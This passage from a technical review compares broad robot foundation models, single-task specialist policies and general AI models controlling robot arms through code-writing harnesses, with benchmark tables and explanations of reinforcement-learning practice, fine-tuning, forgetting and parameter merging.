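| Model | Robot training data | Bridge tasks, Stanford | Bridge tasks, Berkeley | Google robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own model | One dataset | 13% | 13% | – |
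| RT-1 (35 million parameters) | One dataset | 40% | 30% | 92% |
| RT-1-X (35 million) | Nine kinds of arm | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| RT-2-X (55 billion) | Nine kinds of arm | 50% | 30% | 91% |

RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same design, and adding other robots' data lowered success in all three places. This is the negative transfer that theory predicts for small networks. In results reported by O'Neill and colleagues, the larger RT-2-X outperformed RT-1 only at Stanford, tied with it at Berkeley and finished one point behind it on the Google robot. They nonetheless conclude that a large enough model avoids negative transfer and outperforms RT-1. RT-2-X also had about 1,500 times as many parameters as RT-1 and was pretrained on web data, so its win at Stanford is weak evidence that the extra robot data helped.

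A fairer test in the same study compared RT-2-X with RT-2, a model of the same size whose robot data came only from the Google robot. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts and RT-2-X in 61%, so the extra robot data made almost no difference. The researchers then tested the Google robot on skills that appeared only in the Bridge data, which came from a different arm. RT-2-X succeeded in 75.8% of attempts and RT-2 in 27.3%. Removing the Bridge data from RT-2-X's training reduced its success rate to 42.8%. The broader data helped most when it included skills close to those being tested, which is consistent with the theory.

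*OpenVLA* (2024) compared fine-tuned broad models with policies trained from scratch, which is closer to the choice facing a team with one narrow job. OpenVLA is a VLA with seven billion parameters, pretrained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA and Octo, a robot foundation model with 93 million parameters, for seven real-world tasks, using 10 to 150 demonstrations of each. They trained Diffusion Policy, a leading imitation-learning method and the basis of Toyota's later models, from scratch on the same demonstrations.

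On narrow tasks with a single instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, Diffusion Policy matched or beat both pretrained models and moved more smoothly. The pretrained models did better on varied tasks, where several objects were on the table and the instruction determined which one to move. OpenVLA had the highest average success rate and was the only model to reach at least 50% on every task.

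The narrow results go against the prediction that pretraining should win when demonstrations are few. These tasks may have been easy enough to learn from a few dozen demonstrations, so pretraining added little. Differences in design are a less likely explanation. Diffusion Policy planned several movements at a time and used the arm's joint positions as well as recent images, while OpenVLA chose one movement at a time from a single image. But a stripped-down Diffusion Policy with the same inputs and outputs as OpenVLA was also competitive on the narrow tasks. The evidence is also limited, because each model made only 129 attempts over seven tasks. With about 18 attempts per task, a success rate near 50% on any one task has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 23 points.

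Broad models have since adopted much of what made Diffusion Policy good at precise work. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA-OFT, a later fine-tuning method that makes OpenVLA plan several movements at once and output continuous values instead of choosing from 256 steps per dimension. Toyota built its broad model as a diffusion policy from the start, so its comparison used the same design for both approaches. Single-task policies trained from scratch didn't significantly beat specialists fine-tuned from the broad model on any real task, including short ones such as moving a kiwi. *OpenVLA*'s finding that training from scratch suits narrow tasks is therefore weak evidence about current models.

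### A small policy that nearly kept up

*DexJoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) shows that training from scratch can still be competitive. The team simulated 11 tasks for robot hands with 16 joints, from hammering a nail to entering a code on a tablet. Five of the tasks need two arms. For each task, they collected 100 human demonstrations and trained five policies. Three started from scratch: two versions of Diffusion Policy, one using a transformer (DP-T) and the other a convolutional network (DP-C), and ACT, which also plans movements in chunks. The other two were specialists fine-tuned from π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5.

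In each cell of the table, the first number is the success rate (%) when only table height and object positions varied. The second is the rate when camera position, lighting and tabletop texture also varied. Each number comes from 150 attempts. Only the last five tasks use two arms.

| Task | DP-T | DP-C | ACT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer nail | 81.3 / 18.7 | 58.7 / 19.3 | 50.0 / 22.7 | 84.7 / 17.3 | 67.3 / 38.7 |
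| Click mouse | 62.0 / 25.3 | 74.0 / 34.7 | 61.3 / 48.7 | 64.7 / 54.7 | 85.3 / 74.0 |
| Pick bucket | 83.3 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 68.0 | 64.0 / 36.0 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 72.0 / 69.3 |
| Pinch tongs | 22.7 / 18.7 | 57.3 / 28.7 | 31.3 / 23.3 | 24.0 / 18.7 | 12.7 / 5.3 |
| Fold glasses | 53.3 / 11.3 | 54.0 / 15.3 | 47.3 / 7.3 | 72.0 / 39.3 | 27.3 / 20.7 |
| Water plant | 84.0 / 56.0 | 63.3 / 54.0 | 47.3 / 52.7 | 88.7 / 75.3 | 72.7 / 66.0 |
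| Unlock iPad | 8.0 / 2.0 | 52.0 / 12.0 | 9.3 / 0.7 | 36.0 / 32.7 | 12.7 / 0.0 |
| Hanoi | 24.7 / 0.7 | 12.7 / 9.3 | 6.0 / 4.7 | 23.3 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 0.0 |
| Assembly | 4.7 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 1.3 |
| Microwave | 73.3 / 21.3 | 54.0 / 62.7 | 66.0 / 50.0 | 60.0 / 69.3 | 50.7 / 42.0 |
| Photograph | 56.7 / 7.3 | 24.0 / 8.7 | 7.3 / 3.3 | 54.7 / 23.3 | 40.7 / 18.7 |
| **Average** | 50.4 / 20.0 | 47.6 / 28.4 | 35.5 / 22.7 | 54.1 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 30.5 |

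When only the table height and object positions varied, DP-T came within four points of π0.5, although it has only about 100 million parameters and no pretraining. It beat GR00T N1.5, which was extensively pretrained, by ten points. A policy trained from scratch had the highest score on six of the 11 tasks.

When the scene varied as well, π0.5 scored twice as high as DP-T on average, and a policy trained from scratch led on only one task, pinching tongs. Wang and colleagues had trained every policy on similarly varied scenes, so distribution shift does not explain the gap. The tasks had become less narrow, and policies trained from scratch had to learn to handle that variety from 100 demonstrations per task. Broad pretraining had probably already taught π0.5 how to handle some of it.

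The near-tie also depended on how long π0.5 trained. DP-T had led π0.5 on four of the two-armed tasks. When Wang and colleagues increased π0.5's training on those tasks from 60,000 to 120,000 steps, it beat DP-T's earlier scores on all four, and its overall average rose to 59.0%. More training might have helped DP-T too.

Pretraining did not make up for every difference in design. DP-C succeeded in 52% of attempts at entering a code on the tablet, while π0.5 succeeded in 36%, and in 34% after the longer training. DP-C also did clearly better at pinching tongs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the way DP-C feeds image information into its network helps it pick out small details such as buttons. A team that needs only one of these tasks would do better with the small policy, as long as the scene stays the same.

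Wang and colleagues also changed the weight of objects and the stiffness and friction of their joints without retraining the policies. DP-T's average fell from 50.4% to 41.6%, while π0.5's fell only from 54.1% to 52.5%. This fits the idea that breadth protects against unfamiliar conditions, but about two-thirds of DP-T's loss came from one task, clicking the mouse, where it dropped from 62% to zero. In another test, they trained a single policy of each type on all 11 tasks together, and the averages fell to 28.2% for DP-T and 35.0% for π0.5. These joint policies may have needed longer training, because they had no more steps in total than each single-task policy had for one task, so the drops are not clear evidence of severe negative transfer.

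Plus One Robotics' *Generalist vs Specialist* describes a simulation that comes closer to the untested case of plentiful data and a fixed task. In the summer of 2025, the company trained models to move a parcel from a pickup area to a fixed spot, with about 13,000 usable demonstrations. ACT, trained from scratch, did best. SmolVLA, a small VLA, never completed a pick, even after fine-tuning. In theory, a single-task policy should do well in these conditions, but that does not explain why a pretrained model failed completely with so much data. The failure may be due more to SmolVLA or its set-up than to pretraining, and the company published no success rates that would help to settle this.

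## What further training on one task adds, and what it costs

A team that starts from a broad model still has to decide how far to specialise it. The team can fine-tune one copy on all its tasks or a separate copy on each. It can stop training once the robot imitates the demonstrations well, or let it improve further through practice. Specialising usually raises success on the chosen task, sometimes by a lot, but it can make the model worse at other tasks and even at slightly different versions of the same one.

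### One copy per task, or one for all

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets developers test their models on real robots over the internet. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer, watering a plant and plugging in a network cable. The tasks use four types of robot, and each model attempts each task ten times.

Developers can enter in two ways. In the task-specific setting, they fine-tune a separate copy of their model for each task. In the generalist setting, they fine-tune one copy for all the tasks that a given type of robot performs, and the instruction indicates which task to do. Table30's "generalists" are therefore narrower than a robot foundation model used as it is, because each one has trained on the two to eleven tasks it will face. Three base models have scores in both settings:

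| Base model | Separate copy for each task | One shared copy per robot type |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 28.3% | 9.0% |
| π0.5 | 42.7% | 17.7% |
| DM0 | 62.0% | 37.3% |

The gaps for π0 and π0.5 are hard to interpret. The separate copies were trained on all the available demonstrations of their task, up to 1,000, while the shared copies had only about 50 per task. The organisers also tuned the separate copies themselves, while college volunteers tuned the shared ones. Yakefu and colleagues were encouraged that the shared π0.5 sometimes beat the separate copies, for instance at opening a drawer. But it did so on only four tasks, by one or two successes out of ten, which could easily be chance.

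*DM0* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, because one team prepared both versions and trained each shared model on the data from all its robot's tasks. DM0 is a VLA with about two billion parameters from the companies Dexmal and StepFun. Dexmal also helps to run RoboChallenge, although the team has released the models it tested so that others can check them. The separate copies did better on 19 tasks, and the shared models did at least as well on six. Neither succeeded even once on the other five. Averaging the task results by robot shows where the shared models lost most:

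| Robot | Tasks | Separate copies | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR5, one arm | 6 | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Franka, one arm | 2 | 95.0% | 25.0% |
| ARX5, one arm | 11 | 61.8% | 45.5% |
| ALOHA, two arms | 11 | 50.9% | 20.0% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in training. On two tasks with repeated steps, pressing three buttons and watering a plant, the separate copies had an extra training signal for how far the task had progressed. They succeeded in 90% and 80% of attempts, respectively, while the shared models never succeeded. Without those two tasks, the gap narrows to an average of 60.4% for the separate copies and 40.0% for the shared models.

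The shared models may also have had too little training on each task. Each separate copy processed between 1.3 and 4.8 million training examples. A shared model processed 12.8 million, or only about 1.2 million per task on a robot with 11 tasks. Undertraining can't be the whole explanation, because the Franka's two tasks had about 6.4 million examples each, and success at moving objects into a box still fell from 100% to 50%. That looks like interference between tasks, although each policy had only ten attempts.

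The choice of base model mattered about as much as tuning per task. DM0's shared models beat 30 separately tuned copies of π0. By June 2026, the shared models in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) had scored 45%, slightly more than separate copies of π0.5 had scored eight months earlier. A new broad model can therefore outperform an older specialist, though tuning the new model for a single task will probably improve its performance on that task further.

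Small differences on Table30 deserve caution, because whoever sets out the objects can influence the result. Yakefu and colleagues found that developers testing their own model gradually discovered object positions in which it tended to succeed, and kept using them. Table30's testers instead match each scene to a reference image, much as Toyota's operators did.

### What an hour of task data can do, or a few seconds

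The robotics company Generalist also tunes a broad model for each job. Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, describes a base model that learned from more than half a million hours of data from wearable devices on people doing everyday and industrial activities. That data included no robots, so when GEN-1 learns a task, it has to learn to control the robot's body too. The company used about an hour of robot data per task, and reports these success rates:

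| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0, fine-tuned | GEN-1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| **Average** | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The best test of what pretraining added is the comparison between GEN-0, the company's previous model, and the version that had no pretraining. The average rose from 19% without pretraining to 64% with GEN-0. The further rise to 99% with GEN-1 has several causes, because GEN-1 had more data and computing power and the company also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. The company doesn't say whether the hour of robot data includes the robot's own practice.

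The 19% is weak evidence of how well the best single-task policy would do. A design built for very large datasets is a poor choice for learning one task from scratch, and in DexJoCo's simulation, a much smaller policy with no pretraining nearly matched π0.5.

The company doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figures are based on, but it describes long runs without human intervention. GEN-1 packed phones more than 100 times in a row, serviced robot vacuums more than 200 times and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. After *n* attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% for 100 attempts and 0.17% for 1,800. If the company chose these runs because they went well, the true failure rates could be higher than these limits. The company also acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99%, and that some jobs require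 more than 99%.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports how well a broad model does with far less adaptation. GEN-1.5 keeps 30 seconds of sensor data and movements in memory. The team placed a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in that memory, and the robot then attempted the task without any change to the model's parameters. Across ten short tasks, such as opening zips and jars, it succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. After ten training steps on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task.

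The robot can also combine demonstrations in memory. When given one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, it did both in sequence, adding movements between them that neither demonstration contained. The company had not trained the model to learn in this way.

These results are some way from what a factory needs. The company gives no success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration, so it isn't clear how much of the 59% comes from the demonstration. It also says that skills learned this way break down more easily than fine-tuned ones. The tasks were shorter than GEN-1's, so the comparison is rough. Still, it is plausible that a few seconds of data now lets a robot succeed more than half the time, while reaching 99% still takes much more data and usually some practice.

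### How practice takes a robot beyond its demonstrations

A policy trained by behaviour cloning normally can't do much better than its demonstrator. Demonstrators are often slow, because a person steering a robot remotely can't feel the forces on the gripper and sees the scene with a delay. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) compares overcoming this limit to learning to assemble boxes. A teacher shows the technique and corrects mistakes, but the learner still has to practise to become fast and reliable.

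Practice on a single task usually works like this:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy and records what it sensed and did. In some systems, a person takes over when the robot gets into trouble. The correction then serves as a demonstration for a situation that the policy handles badly.
2. A person or an automatic check decides whether the attempt succeeded, which determines the reward.
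3. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict future reward. Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and V(s) is the expected total if the robot simply follows its policy from there.
4. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage*. It measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Training makes actions with a high advantage more likely.
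5. The robot practises again with the new policy. The critic has to keep learning too, because its old predictions describe the old policy.

A made-up example shows why this improves both reliability and speed. A robot is holding a connector slightly askew in front of a socket. Plugging it in earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.99. Pushing ahead takes 50 steps and works half the time, so its value is 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.30. Backing off to realign takes 80 steps and works 95% of the time, so its value is 0.95 × 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.43. If the policy currently chooses each option half the time, V is about 0.36. Backing off then has an advantage of about +0.06 and pushing ahead about −0.06, so the robot learns to realign.

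Suppose that during practice the robot happens to realign and insert the connector in 60 steps. This faster movement has a value of about 0.52, so its advantage is +0.16 and training strongly favours it. The robot can learn the movement even if no demonstration contains it, as long as the robot tries it and the critic scores it as better.

An earlier system, HIL-SERL (2024), combined demonstrations, human corrections and reinforcement learning that needs relatively little practice. *FIERCE* credits it with showing that practice on real robots can improve policies for precise manipulation.

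Physical Intelligence applied a similar mixture to a VLA. *π\*0.6* (2025) introduces a method called RECAP, which gives the policy an estimate of each action's advantage as an extra input during training. Because the estimate distinguishes good attempts from poor ones, the policy can learn from both. When the robot is working, the system sets this input to a high advantage to get better actions. The company first trained a broad model in this way, then specialised it through practice on each job.

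On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso on a professional machine. Amin (2026), the conference version of the paper, adds that they folded varied laundry in real homes for hours and assembled boxes in a factory.

Unless failed attempts take much longer than successful ones, most of the extra throughput must have come from working faster. If a policy fails in 20% of attempts, halving that rate raises successes per 100 attempts only from 80 to 90. To double its throughput, the robot would also need to make about 1.8 times as many attempts an hour. GEN-1 shows a similar gain in speed. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, whereas GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. The company attributes this partly to learning from experience. GEN-1 can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

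A large model isn't always necessary for this. *FIERCE*, from September 2026, trains a small policy by imitation first and then by practice. Its reward combines four terms:

reward = outcome − time cost − β × (predicted risk of failure) + α × (gain in progress)

The numbers α and β set how much the last two terms count. The risk term is there because progress can mislead. Pushing a crooked connector towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back looks like a setback and may save the attempt. The team tested the method on two tasks with a real robot arm, allowing 300 practice attempts for each:

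| Policy | Peg in hole | Cup stacking |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 as it was | 40% | 50% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned by imitation | 78% | 82% |
| Small policy, imitation only | 30% | 38% |
| Small policy, practice without the risk term | 82% | 88% |
| Small policy, practice with the full reward | 91% | 93% |

Practice raised the small policy's average from 34% to 92%, well above the fine-tuned π0.5's 80%. For 95% of decisions, the small policy took no more than about 22 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action, compared with about 94 for π0.5. But π0.5 had only imitated successful attempts, so the two policies differed in training method as well as size. A π0.5 that had practised the task 300 times might have done as well or better. The team trained each policy only once and did not fully document the number of test attempts. It also did not measure throughput, and faster decisions may not mean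 more pegs in holes, since the arm itself takes time to move.

### Putting the gains back into one model

A company that has twenty jobs but does not want twenty specialists could train a specialist on each job, then use the specialists' successful attempts to teach one shared policy. In generalist-specialist learning, a similar method from 2022, a shared policy trains until it stops improving, copies of it specialise on parts of the problem, and the shared policy then resumes training using the specialists' demonstrations.

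*UniDex-ViTac* (Lee, Heo and Yang, 2026) measured how much performance is lost when a shared policy learns from specialists. A robot hand had to grasp one of ten household objects, lift it 20 centimetres and hold it for three seconds. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train ten specialists, one for each object, then trained a shared policy to imitate 10,000 of the specialists' successful attempts. The specialists succeeded in 94.3% of attempts on average and the shared policy in 68.3%, a gap of 26 percentage points. The gap for individual objects ranged from 3.6 points for a bottle of bleach to 46.8 for a mug.

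Differences in the information available to the policies may also contribute to this gap. The simulator gave the specialists information such as each object's exact position, weight and friction, and they also had a recording of a person's movements to follow. The shared policy had only a depth camera's view, the hand and arm's own positions, and four signals showing which fingertips were touching something. It can therefore run on a real robot, which doesn't normally have the information the specialists need. It succeeded there in 73 of 110 attempts, including 31 of 50 with objects it had never trained on.

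Another experiment from the same study is better evidence about the effect of breadth. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one policy on all ten objects, with the same privileged inputs, rewards and network as the specialists. It received 10,000 training updates, as many as the ten specialists had in total, but ended training at 56.0%. The inputs can't explain the gap between this policy and the specialists, so the objects probably did interfere with one another in a network of that size. A shared policy trained to imitate the specialists did better than the jointly trained one, even though it had poorer inputs. However, the 56.0% figure comes from a single run and was measured at the end of training, not in a separate test.

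*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (November 2026) trains one generalist policy on many simulated tasks, without training specialists. The policy improved across the tasks but still performed worse on them than single-task experts.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a broad model from April 2026, seems to have narrowed the gap further. *FIERCE* describes it as performing comparably to specialised reinforcement-learning policies on selected tasks. The website Live in the Future reports that π0.7 matched the company's own fine-tuned specialists at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes, the kinds of job π\*0.6 had practised.

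π0.7's training data include attempts by various earlier policies, as well as data from many robots and videos of people. Each attempt can carry labels for its speed and quality, and the operator can then ask for fast, good work. This may also reduce negative transfer. Without labels, a slow attempt and a fast one at the same task pull the policy in different directions, but with labels the policy can learn both as answers to different requests.

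This is the best evidence so far that one model can combine several specialists' gains, but it comes from a company comparing its own models on tasks it selected. Practice on individual tasks is still necessary, because a broad model can learn expert behaviour from recorded attempts only if some policy has already produced them.

### What a narrow policy loses

Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*, measured how quickly a specialist fails when its task changes. They trained six specialists by reinforcement learning in simulation, one for each kind of tool. Each specialist learned to move a single object, such as a red brush, along a single path. The broad policy learned to move thousands of randomly generated objects, each with a simple handle and head, to random positions. It never trained on the test tools or paths.

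Each policy had to bring the tool to a series of target positions, and its score was the share of targets it reached to within two centimetres. The results in simulation were:

| Test | Specialists | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, same path | High | Matched the specialists |
| Same object, new path | Reached only the first few targets, which lift the tool | Remained high |
| New object, same path | Lowest score | Remained high |

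Swapping a red brush for a blue one hurt the specialists' performance more than changing the path did. The broad policy did no worse than the specialists on the tasks they were trained on. Its inputs made it easier to generalise, because it received the tool's position and a rough box around the part to grip, and so didn't have to handle differences in colour or texture.

The score measures only movement, so a policy could score well by bringing a hammer to every target without driving in the nail. These specialists also had no broad pretraining, so their failures show what a policy doesn't learn from narrow data. That is a different problem from a broad model forgetting its earlier training when it is fine-tuned. Toyota's fine-tuned specialists, for example, coped with changed conditions better than its single-task policies did.

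Forgetting happens because fine-tuning changes parameters that other tasks also rely on. When the training data cover only one task, nothing penalises the model for getting worse at the rest. Fine-tuning can also weaken instruction-following for a similar reason. If every demonstration has the same instruction, the policy can reach a low error without using it, and may then carry out the task it was trained on whatever the operator asks for.

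The method of training affects how much a model forgets. The November study compared three ways to use the robot's practice:

- *Filtered fine-tuning* keeps the successful attempts and trains the policy to imitate them.
- *Best-of-N* leaves the policy's parameters alone. The policy proposes several actions, and a critic chooses the one it rates highest.
- *OGPO* changes the policy's parameters so that it produces actions the critic rates highly.

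Filtered fine-tuning tended to make the policy worse at tasks outside the practice set. The two methods that use a critic, best-of-N and OGPO, avoided this. Best-of-N can't erase anything from the policy because it leaves the policy unchanged. OGPO's result is more surprising because the method changes the policy's parameters. Both methods also improved performance on tasks the policy had never practised, and OGPO improved it most. This happened only when the new tasks were related to the practised ones and the practice tasks required varied solutions. A team that practises only one task can't count on the same protection against getting worse at others.

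Merging offers another way to limit the loss. The team keeps the broad model's parameters, θ₀, and fine-tunes a copy to get θ₁. It then combines the two:

θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Setting α to 0 gives the original broad model, setting it to 1 gives the specialist, and values in between keep part of the change. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, merged policies did better than both the broad model and the specialist on altered versions of the new task, while retaining the broad model's general abilities. Merging needs no further training, only tests to choose α. It is most useful when a robot's job may change or grow. If the job is fixed, a team can use the specialist and keep the original model on file.

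Developers can also protect a model's broader abilities during training, as DM0's developers do by including some image-and-text data in the training data and stopping the training signal for continuous movements from altering the part of the model that handles language and images. These measures protect general knowledge more than they protect other robot skills. In the final stage, each single-task copy of DM0 trained only on its own task.

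The simplest protection is to change the model less. Ten training steps changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15%, and placing a demonstration in its memory did not change them. (General AI models can also learn from experience without changing their parameters, by keeping written notes.) Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 improvises more after fewer training steps. After one step of training to put a block into a bowl, the robot removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl, although none of the task's demonstrations had shown this.

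Some of the models trained only to put one block into one bowl also began sorting blocks by colour unprompted. This kind of behaviour is useful in a home, but it can be a nuisance in a narrow job.

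## General AI models controlling robots directly

The policies in the last two sections all learned to move from recordings of physical tasks or from practice at them. In September 2026, researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could choose a robot arm's movements without training it in either way themselves. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only two months earlier, Anthropic had tested frontier models on one simulated benchmark, and none completed more than 5.5% of its tasks. By November, Apple had used a general AI model to control real arms, succeeding in 104 of 108 attempts.

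### How the control loop works

Apple's system, AMP1, is a *harness*, software that connects a general AI model to a robot's cameras and motors. In each turn, the model writes Python code, and the harness runs it and returns the output, any errors and any images the code displayed. The harness has no ready-made routines for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model has to write its own.

Bagherieh and colleagues follow one simulated episode in which Claude Opus 5.5 puts a banana in a bowl in eight turns:

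1. The model's code reads the instruction, lists the objects the harness has detected, and displays two camera views.
2. The model fits a box around the banana's measured points and looks up the gripper's position and the height of the table.
3. A banana is curved, so its centre can lie in the empty space beside it. The model aims for the measured point nearest the centre, plans to close the fingers across the banana's width, and previews the motion. A collision check warns that the gripper would hit the table.
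4. It raises the grasp slightly and moves the arm.
5. The wrist camera shows the banana between the fingers, so the model closes the gripper and lifts.
6. The gripper has closed further during the lift, which the model takes to mean that the banana slipped or turned. It locates the bowl again and plans a path high enough to clear the rim.
7. Allowing for a banana that now hangs about 7 centimetres below the gripper, it carries the fruit over the bowl and lowers it.
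8. It opens the gripper, and the simulator registers a success.

The model doesn't steer the arm continuously. It sets a series of waypoints, each with a gripper position and orientation, an arrival time, and a command to open or close. The harness fills in the path. If the gripper should be at p₀ at time t₀ and at p₁ at time t₁, its position in between is

p(t) = p₀ + σ(u)(p₁ − p₀), where u = (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

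Here *u* runs from 0 to 1, and σ is a fifth-degree polynomial that also runs from 0 to 1 and keeps the motion smooth. At every control step (15 times a second in RoboLab), the harness uses ordinary geometry, not a learned policy, to calculate the joint angles that put the gripper in the right place. If the gripper can't reach a point, or a joint would have to move too fast, the harness rejects the whole motion and returns the reason. The model repaired a rejected plan in 40% of RoboLab episodes. The harness does not reject motions that would cause a collision, so the model has to check for those itself. The model also can't change a motion once the arm has started.

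### AMP1 against trained policies

On RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Claude Opus 5.5. On the public leaderboard, which NVIDIA maintains, the best VLA, BiMind v0.5, had scored 49.2%, and the best WAM, FLUX 3 Action, had scored 42.9%. By 5 December, the leaderboard listed AMP1 at 86.0%, from a larger run of 3,000 attempts, and a new best WAM, Praxis-1, at 46.2%. On the most complex tasks, AMP1 succeeded in 79.1% of attempts, compared with 42.4% for the best trained policy.

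AMP1 also depended much less on clear instructions. When instructions left out the names or features of objects, AMP1 with Gemini lost less than two percentage points, while FLUX 3 Action fell from 42.9% to 28.4% and π0.5 from 28.0% to 15.2%.

AMP1 had better sensor data than most of its rivals, including depth measurements and exact camera positions, but this explains only a small part of the gap. With ordinary images alone, Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, although it needed 53.5 model calls per attempt instead of 34.8. It worked out the wrist camera's position by moving the gripper to known places, matching features between the images, and solving for the position that best fit the matches.

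Bagherieh and colleagues traced 121 of AMP1's 173 remaining failures with Gemini to the benchmark, which included objects that a standard grasp cannot hold and automatic checks that rejected correct results. Trained policies faced the same problems, but these problems caused only about 10% of AMP1's attempts to fail, so they can't explain its lead of more than 35 points.

For the real trials, the team set up three identical one-armed robots and devised 12 tasks. AMP1 ran on Opus 5.5. Each system attempted each task nine times, from matched starting positions. The table gives the number of successes out of nine and the average time of the successful attempts.

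| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put Rubik's cube to the left of the bowl | 5 (18 s) | 9 (20 s) | 9 (94 s) |
| Put cube and banana in the bowl | 9 (26 s) | 9 (30 s) | 9 (182 s) |
| Put all red things in the grey bin | 5 (53 s) | 7 (39 s) | 9 (192 s) |
| Pack canned foods into the bin | 2 (78 s) | 7 (40 s) | 9 (208 s) |
| Put all lemons and the orange on the plate | 0 | 0 | 9 (190 s) |
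| Put all tools except the hammer in the right bin | 3 (143 s) | 2 (79 s) | 9 (403 s) |
| Pour blue cubes onto the plate | 1 (34 s) | 5 (43 s) | 7 (235 s) |
| Put upturned bowl on the plate | 2 (92 s) | 0 | 7 (484 s) |
| Nest cups inside the largest cup | 1 (25 s) | 3 (38 s) | 9 (262 s) |
| Pick up the yellow cube | 2 (214 s) | 7 (96 s) | 9 (320 s) |
| Push four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 9 (601 s) |
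| Cover cubes with cups, then uncover the yellow one | 0 | 0 | 9 (226 s) |
| **All tasks** | **30 of 108 (62 s)** | **49 of 108 (44 s)** | **104 of 108 (280 s)** |

AMP1 took 280 seconds on average, 211 of which it spent reasoning. Its lead was largest where the robot had to work out which objects to move or find an unusual way to move them. The trained policies often picked up the wrong object, including the hammer that the instruction excluded, or kept attempting a grasp that could not work. When a collision stopped the arm, AMP1 could clear the fault and continue, whereas the same fault ended a rival's attempt. If such faults had ended AMP1's attempts too, it would have succeeded in 94 of 108, and in only three of nine at packing cans.

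### A test of breadth

The study's methods do not mention training π0.5 or FLUX 3 Action on any of the 12 tasks. The team placed the cameras roughly where they had been during the policies' training, but the tasks were otherwise unfamiliar to the policies. Like the RoboLab scores, the trials therefore compare general AI models with broad robot policies, not with specialists. A policy fine-tuned to pack those cans might have done much better than seven out of nine.

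Even so, the easy tasks matter to anyone with a narrow job. All three systems put the cube and the banana in the bowl nine times out of nine, and π0.5 did it seven times as fast as AMP1. The comparison is less clear for packing cans. If each of FLUX 3 Action's two failures had used the full five minutes allowed, it would still have completed the task about 29 times an hour, compared with 17 for AMP1, but it would also have left about eight failures an hour for someone to sort out. These figures are rough because there were only nine attempts per task, but they come from a policy with no training on the job.

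LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark, alters tasks from an older benchmark by either swapping the positions of objects or changing the instruction to name a different object. On 60 such tasks, a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on the benchmark's demonstrations succeeded in 34.9% of attempts, while AMP1, which had no demonstrations, succeeded in 95.2%.

This is strong evidence against relying on a fine-tuned policy when the job may change. It doesn't show how well the policy does the job it was trained on, because every LIBERO-PRO task differs from the original. Similarly, the specialists in *SimToolReal* did well on their own paths and objects but failed when given a new path or a new object. HarnessPAI used both kinds of model, running a fine-tuned VLA under a program that a general AI model had written. It scored 96.5% on LIBERO-PRO, slightly better than AMP1, although it had refined the program on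 some of the test layouts.

### RoboDojo, where trained policies sometimes win easily

RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, better shows how much training on a task helps. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra 50 attempts at each task and compared it with 40 robot foundation models on the public leaderboard. Astra received three ordinary camera images and chose a target position for one or both grippers. After checking the result, it could repeat the process, up to 100 times. Astra averaged 22.5%, ahead of the best trained policy, DM0.5, at 19.3%.

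The averages conceal enormous differences between tasks. These are some of the most lopsided:

| Task | Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Complete a set of four mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
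| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |

Astra did well when the hard part was understanding what to do, and badly when it was moving precisely, quickly or in a coordinated way. Across the precision tasks, it succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 20.4% for the trained policy GalaxeaVLA. In the tower task, for example, Astra sometimes knocked over stacked blocks while reaching for the next one.

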